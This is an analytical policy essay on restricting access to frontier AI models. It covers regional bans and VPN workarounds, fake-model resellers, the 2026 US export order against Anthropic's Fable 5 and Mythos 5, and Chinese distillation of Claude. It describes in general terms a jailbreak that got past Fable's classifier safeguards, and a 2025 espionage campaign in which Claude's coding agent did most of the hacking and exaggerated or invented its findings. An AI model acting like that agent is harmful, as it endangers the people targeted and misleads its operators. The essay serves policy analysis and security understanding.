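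Both versions found that Italians looked for ways around the block. In the 2023 version, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of a harder-to-block part of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. The search figure does not measure VPN use, and neither figure shows how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

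The study covers only four working days after the block, and rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant, which used OpenAI's technology, remained available. It shows that people looked for ways around the block within days, but it can't show how a long ban on the only good model would affect them.

### The market in resold access

By 2026 users in China could pay someone else to get round a ban for them. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes an open trade in which resellers offer Anthropic's models to Chinese developers for as little as 10 per cent of the official price. The customers include far more than AI laboratories. In October 2026 IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reported that the market was growing rapidly.

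A reseller passes a customer's request to a model and returns the answer, and the customer has to trust that the answer came from the model they asked for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, most of them by authors in places such as China where access is restricted. Fifteen of the 17 had no identifiable company behind them, and four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

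The researchers tested eight models at three of the services, for 24 combinations. They sent each one a fixed set of questions and compared the style of the answers with a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 looked like a different model from the one advertised. Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, returned answers resembling those of a small Chinese open-weight model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google's API and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

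When the researchers tested the matching method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Not every mismatch cheated the buyer, since four of the eleven pointed to a newer or larger model from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Flash, appeared to be genuine at all three services. A buyer who shopped around could therefore get the genuine model at least some of the time.

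A newer test supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues compared answers from 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with answers from the official APIs (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They found suspicious differences at seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price and at two of the ten that did not. The samples are small, so this contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results had changed, so a reseller that delivers the right model one week may not do so the next.

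Five resellers also reported thousands more units of input text than the official API counted for the same request, and Wu and colleagues confirmed that customers of one reseller paid for the extra. But for 11 of the 20 resellers, they found no sign that buyers were getting a different model from the one advertised. They tested English-language services from the United States, so these rates may not hold for resellers in China.

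For small-scale use, a regional ban causes almost no delay and may not even raise the price. But users who buy access through a reseller take other risks. The model may be a fake, the service may disappear, and the reseller can read everything they send and receive. A student may not mind being read, but an intelligence service would have to think hard before sending a reseller details of its targets.

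### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's ban on users in China did not stop a Chinese state-backed group from using Claude for espionage. Anthropic caught the group in September 2025, the same month it announced its ownership rule, and disclosed the campaign that November. The group had roughly thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group built software that directed Claude's coding agent from one stage of an attack to the next. The agent scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. It did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones, but it was new for an agent to do so much without supervision.

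Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent often exaggerated or made up its findings, so the operators had to check its work. The figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and its monitoring worked.

Supporters of hosted models can cite this case in their favour, because Anthropic could see the misuse and close the accounts, which it could not have done if the users had downloaded the weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead over China, also objects that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. This is true, though Anthropic competes with the companies that release those models.

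The reply is right that hosting limited the damage, but Anthropic detected the group only after it had broken into several organisations, and closing its accounts did not recover what it had stolen. The case also provides no evidence about groups that Anthropic has not noticed. The group could still use its methods, and the software it had built around the agent, with another model.

The reply also supports hosting and monitoring, which a provider can do without banning anyone by region. A ban may even make monitoring harder, because programmers in China who can't hold accounts in their own names may buy access from resellers instead. One reseller's account may carry requests from hundreds of people, which makes it harder for the provider to study each customer's behaviour separately and detect a hacking group among them.

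Lifting the ban would not stop a state's hackers, who could still work through front companies. It would also let Chinese companies use the models openly and as heavily as they like, which Anthropic's ownership rule was meant to prevent. The ban probably does more to inconvenience those companies, which need extensive and reliable access, than to stop a small group of spies who need only a few accounts for a few weeks.

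## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The cut-off lasted 18 days. Anthropic's own bans on Chinese users were voluntary and based on customers' location and ownership rather than nationality. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known US export control on a particular frontier model.

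### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that Anthropic trusts to use its strongest models for defensive security work. Limiting a model to approved organisations is known as trusted-partner access.

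The safeguards matter because the underlying model is very good at hacking. Anthropic rates it above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange as it happens, to keep that ability from the public. If a request or an answer looks like hacking, the classifier stops Fable from responding. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on the day of the launch that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and that it also takes over for some questions about biology.

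Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. They should allow a question about why a program crashes and block a request for a chain of exploits to take over a server. A request to find the security flaws in a piece of code is ambiguous, and Fable's classifiers block it. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as part of what Anthropic calls a safety margin.

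A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin or the ambiguous requests next to it, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the company's staff, outside firms and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would find lesser jailbreaks and that probably nobody could prevent them all.

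### From release to shutdown and back

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a jailbreak almost immediately. It got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. A person close to the White House said Amazon told the government about the jailbreak, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon would not discuss the matter.

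The government contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. The same person said officials had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it. Officials now tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic says nobody told it why, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. At 5.21 that afternoon the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

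Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers within hours. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks officials wanted this result. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, he argues that they used export control as a legal tool to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. He offers no direct evidence, but whatever officials intended, American businesses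 would have found it hard to follow an order limited to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a model without anyone logging in, and that the employee behind a request may be a foreign national.

By Sunday more than 80 security executives and specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

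Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first, though to far fewer people.

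On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and the company was still working with the government to expand access to its other partners at home and abroad.

### The jailbreak and the equivalence test

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails that separate the public model from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Rozenshtein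 quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were few, simple and already known. It then tested how much the jailbreak had added to what people could do without Fable. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the one demonstration of an exploit reproduced it. They included Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, two OpenAI models, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

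Anthropic ran this test itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic, though they weren't entirely neutral either. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, but he had organised the open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and described the prompts as supporting defensive work. She appears to be the specialist Anthropic brought in to assess them.

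The test is good evidence that the contents of Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It doesn't fully resolve Sacks's worry about what else the same jailbreak might reach, because results on a few easy flaws can't show that the method would have failed on hard ones. The evidence on that question is thinner. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government has published nothing to show that the jailbreak went further.

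Anthropic has the stronger argument so far about the size of the danger. No public document settles the separate question of whether Amodei refused a clear request to fix the problem.

Hoefer describes two tests. The first is whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do, and the order plainly fails it, at least for the capability in Amazon's report. The order could pass the second, which is only whether the model has a sensitive capability. But under that test, officials had as much reason to act on 9 June as on 12 June, because the underlying model had the same abilities on both days.

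### Suspected Chinese access and the Pentagon dispute

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it was unclear which group it was, how it might have gained access, and what the basis was for the White House's suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

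Two other stories may lie behind the suspicion. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions a claim that Anthropic angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, but he takes no side on it. Neither story establishes that anyone in China used the model. In *China-linked entity obtained Mythos access*, the forecasting firm FutureSearch put the probability that such an entity had gained access at roughly 20 per cent. It thought the Korean company almost certainly had access but doubted that anyone could fairly call it China-linked. The estimate is based on public reports and adds no new evidence.

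Lutnick's letter doesn't show whether there was a report of actual access. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He had to cite such a risk to use one of his legal powers, so he would probably have written the same thing either way.

The scope of the order suggests more strongly that officials were worried about who had Mythos. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards than Fable and relied mainly on Anthropic's choice of partners, so a jailbreak of Fable made no difference to it. Amazon's report alone therefore gave officials little reason to take Mythos 5 away from those partners. Concern about the partners would explain both that decision and the list of approved organisations that followed on 26 June. Officials may have had a simpler reason, since the two products share one model. Concern about who had Mythos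 probably played some part, but there is no public proof that a Chinese group had it.

Critics also suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as vindication and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Sacks denied that the order had any connection to the earlier dispute.

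### The legal basis

In American export rules, "technology" roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The order was lawful only if three disputable claims are true: that the models fell under those rules, that Lutnick had the power to require a licence, and that giving someone access counted as an export.

The government had tried once before to bring AI models under export controls. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of advanced models to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*. It chose not to enforce the rule and, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion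 Rule* recounts, promised a replacement without saying what form it would take. Even if enforced, the 2025 rule would not have stopped ordinary customers from using Fable, since it covered only weights.

In June 2026 Lutnick therefore had to rely on other powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the act requires.

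The other power comes from the export regulations, which let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS had often sent chip companies such notices, known as is-informed letters, but these usually concerned specific customers. The June order applied worldwide, so Anthropic needed a licence even to let ordinary users in countries such as Portugal use Fable. Mayer Brown accepts that there were public grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. Lutnick did not say which controlled items the models were supposed to help people develop, produce or use.

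The last step is probably the weakest. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if the foreigner receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and cloud companies had relied on them for years.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The bill's existence suggests that BIS lacked this authority, although Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already claims. Even if the act had been in force, the government would still have had to show that Fable was subject to the export rules, because the act covers remote use only of items already under them.

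A narrower argument, that some of a model's outputs are controlled technology, might support an order to block answers containing exploit code. It less clearly supports a ban that also stops foreigners from using Fable to translate a letter, unless the safeguards were too poor for a narrower order to work. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the safeguards.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion employed remote developers in Canada who had lost access to Fable. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's models came back, so the court never ruled. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana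 Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". A short order is hard to challenge because the government can withdraw it before a judge rules and rely on the same view of the law next time.

### What the order delayed

The delay gained by the cut-off, D, was zero for the capability in Amazon's report. An attacker could find the same flaws with GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both still on sale, or with Kimi K2.7, which could be downloaded.

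The stronger hacking abilities of the underlying model are a different matter, because no widely available model matched them. An attacker could get at them through Fable only with a much more serious jailbreak than Amazon's, and nobody is known to have had one. The shutdown cost anyone looking for one 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. Since the model then came back, waiting was itself a route, and D could not be longer than 19 days:

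D = min(19 days, T1, ..., Tn)

If no such jailbreak exists, the order gained nothing here. If someone would have found one in late June, the order gained up to 19 days, plus any protection the improved safeguards gave afterwards.

The order could have been more effective against a group already using Mythos 5 through one of Anthropic's partners. That group would have lost the model on 12 June and regained it only if its partner did. Cutting off access makes most sense in this case, but the case depends entirely on the unproven report about China. The group would also have kept every flaw and exploit it had already found.

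Everyone who used Fable lost access to it for 19 days, and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The American organisations on Lutnick's list waited at least 14 days for Mythos 5. Foreign partners waited longer, even though many of them defend networks that American companies depend on. Swire gives the example of European banks, whose failure would also hurt the United States.

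It is harder to say how much security work stopped. Defenders who had only Fable lost a better general coding model and little else, because Fable's classifiers already passed most requests for security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Some critics argued both that Fable gave attackers nothing special and that losing it badly hurt defenders, but these claims are in some tension. The complaint about losing Mythos 5 is stronger.

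Mozilla's results give some idea of how useful such a model is. The company used Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic had held back in April, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs for Firefox 148. The two efforts may have differed in scale, so the counts are not a precise comparison, but Mythos Preview was evidently a large improvement. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many other companies, had used Mythos Preview to combine minor bugs in its own systems and test whether an attacker could exploit the result. Anthropic said on 12 June that its other models were unaffected. If that included Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners could keep using it and lost only what Mythos 5 added. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unfixed because of the order.

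The order delayed neither attackers nor defenders on the task in Amazon's report. It certainly delayed the defenders who had been using the strongest capabilities, but it delayed attackers only if some of them already had access to those capabilities or were about to get it.

### Concessions from Anthropic

The best argument for the order is that it worked as leverage. The government says Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak when officials asked, before the order. Within three weeks of the order, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, a share of its computing power for testing and research, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks and misuse. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, seen by Thomas, Freifeld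 and Seetharaman of Reuters, reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments.

There is also a case for acting before the facts were clear. On 12 June officials had a report from a company that had invested billions in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to harm it. They could not know whether the jailbreak was universal. If it was, hundreds of millions of people could have used the strongest hacking model in the world after a few prompts. No later order could have recovered what they had already obtained, whereas a hosted model can be switched back on after a few weeks.

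However, the concessions were smaller than they look. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it says its commitments partly reflect that work. The new classifier blocks a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave people nothing they could not get from other models. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback when she wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

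The government could probably have achieved most of this with a narrower order. It could have suspended Fable alone and left Mythos 5 with its approved partners, as it did for some of them two weeks later. It could also have given Anthropic a few days to respond to written evidence. If Sacks is right that Amodei flatly refused, some compulsion may have been necessary, but that doesn't explain why the order had to be so broad.

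Anthropic's proposal for judging future jailbreaks may be more useful than the classifier. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score close to zero on the first measure. If officials agreed to use the scale, it would help them distinguish such a finding from a serious one.

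### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The order soon affected OpenAI too. On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted Anthropic's approved partners, OpenAI announced three versions of a new model, GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. It had planned to release them to everyone, but at the government's request it started with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each one.

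OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Sol as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI accepted the limited release as a short-term step but opposed it as a long-term arrangement because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. The administration cleared a broad launch some twelve days later, on about 8 July.

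The delay disrupted no existing products, because nobody had yet built one on GPT-5.6. The June order may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to stage the release. Miller argued that sanctions work mostly on those who give way before anyone punishes them, and OpenAI gave way to a request two weeks after it saw the order hit Anthropic. But OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month, starting before the order, so it might have accepted some limits anyway.

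On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using it to create a mandatory licensing system. Lutnick sent his letter ten days later, and critics on both sides of politics concluded that the government had created a licensing system anyway. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning think tank, called the result a de facto preapproval regime, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a left-leaning one, reached the same view. The White House maintained in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), but companies had good reason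 to behave as though it had.

The administration completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported in September that it was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner, who had also written the Center for American Progress analysis, listed in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) basic points that outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

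One feature of the framework did become public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would exempt lower-cost open models. The exemption would spare small developers and researchers a review they could hardly afford, but the government would then review the models it can later switch off while exempting many that it can't. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable on Amazon's exploit, would have been beyond the framework's reach even without the exemption, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and the weights were already public.

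Congress had not replaced the arrangement by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counted three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. The Center for American Progress wants the government to publish its reasons for any block and a court to review the decision. Anthropic asks for much the same. Even on the day of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

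## Distillation: training rival models on a hosted model's answers

While American officials and Anthropic argued over Fable in June 2026, Chinese developers were using other Claude models to train rival models. Alibaba alone sent Claude more than 151 million requests and received answers to them between May and July, an average of 1.6 million a day, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic says Alibaba was collecting many of these answers for distillation.

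Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over developers who distill another company's model without permission. Distillation matters for a policy of cutting off access because it lets a developer copy a capability without obtaining the model's weights.

### How one model learns from another

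The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. The student's developer writes prompts covering whatever it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains the student on these pairs of prompts and answers.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes the student's weights so that the teacher's answers become more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

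L = −Σ log p(answer | prompt)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer, and the sum runs over all the collected pairs. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the untrained student assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.01, so it adds 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the answer's probability rises to about 0.5 and it adds only 0.7 to the loss.

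A developer that owns the teacher can use more than its answers. It can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, with this loss at each step:

−Σ q(token) log p(token)

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher would continue "The meeting was" with "cancelled" 60 per cent of the time, "postponed" 30 per cent and "moved" 10 per cent. The full list gives the student all three probabilities at once, whereas a saved answer contains only one of the three words. Someone who sees only answers would have to send the same prompt about 100 times to estimate the 60 per cent figure with a standard error of five percentage points.

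Providers can withhold the model's token probabilities by returning only text. This makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, because over a very large number of answers, training on the text leads the student to the same result as training on the probabilities.

Providers can also withhold the teacher's reasoning. Recent models write out their reasoning on hard problems before they answer, and this text is valuable training material because it shows the student how to reach an answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls it "protected reasoning". OpenAI and Anthropic now hide or summarise it, and much of their effort against distillation in 2026 went into keeping it from rival developers.

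A student model's developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training favours the attempts that earn high marks. Anthropic found DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using Claude to grade work against set criteria. Losing access disrupts grading more than it disrupts training on saved answers, because the teacher has to be available whenever the student produces new work.

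### The price of a few million answers

Suppose an average exchange has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000, and the provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The prompt costs half a cent and the answer five cents, for a total of 5.5 cents. Sixteen million exchanges would then use 48 billion tokens and cost $880,000, while 151 million would use 453 billion tokens and cost about $8.3 million.

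Exchanges with a coding agent cost more because the model has to read long files and the record of its earlier steps. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, each exchange costs 20 cents, and 151 million exchanges cost about $30 million. A buyer who pays a reseller a tenth of the official price would spend about $3 million. A company of Alibaba's size could afford either sum.

Training on the answers is also fairly cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (weight) the model uses on that token. If the student uses 32 billion parameters per token, one pass through the 302 billion tokens of answers in the larger example takes about 5.8 × 10^22 operations. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at a realistic 40 per cent of their top speed, could finish in under two days.

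But the student has to be a capable model already, and building one takes far more computing. DeepSeek trained V3, its main model of late 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 49 times as many as in the example. So distillation reduces a developer's need for chips but doesn't remove it.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three are Chinese developers, so Anthropic's regional ban already barred them. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September report gave much larger figures and added more companies, including Zhipu AI, which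 now calls itself Z.ai outside China.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
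| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | no period |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September figures cover periods of different lengths, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They also include exchanges that produced no new training answers. Alibaba used Claude for its own engineering work, and over one ten-day period Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection. In February Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, fewer than it counted in an average July afternoon and evening.

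Some of the traffic came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic reports that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance camera footage of one person in Chengdu. Anthropic's ban is partly meant to keep Claude from the Chinese military, but this customer was apparently using Claude without knowing it.

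OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. On 30 September OpenAI reported that it had disrupted an attempt, begun in the first week of July, to extract protected reasoning from its models. It linked part of the activity to Moonshot but "did not offer hard evidence", according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs*.

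Anthropic's attributions are more specific. It says that account details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these claims. It also competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them.

The companies have said little in reply. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the September report, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story published by Internazionale. DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its underlying model had trained on web pages that might contain some of those models'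 output.

Reuters found evidence that does not depend on the American companies. In November 2026, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers published a method for using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for small Qwen models. Chinese companies were also selling software that automates the process.

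The documents confirm that Chinese developers widely train on American models' answers, some of them openly, but not the numbers of fraudulent accounts. Most of the named examples are small and use models that were old by 2026. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found none that told companies to distil American models.

### Style, reasoning and agent skills

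In 2023 there was good reason to think that distillation transferred little of value. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open-weight models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The models mostly learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. People rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and ability the models closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily.

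Later experiments gave very different results for reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports a larger experiment on a closely related Alibaba model. After training on about 800,000 examples from R1, the model solved 73 per cent of the same competition's problems. DeepSeek also trained the original Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and that version solved 47 per cent.

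A thousand worked problems can't contain much mathematics that was new to the student model. It had probably learned most of what it needed in its original training, and the examples taught it to work at length and check its steps. This would explain why the student models of 2023, which were smaller and weaker to begin with, gained much less. If so, distillation most helps developers whose own models are already fairly close to the teacher. Alibaba and Moonshot fit that description better than a criminal group does, though the group can download any models those companies publish.

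There is less public evidence about agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those that saw the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. Anthropic says its research found large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gives no figures. Both companies are defending their decision to hide reasoning from customers, but their findings are plausible because they agree with the published results on mathematics.

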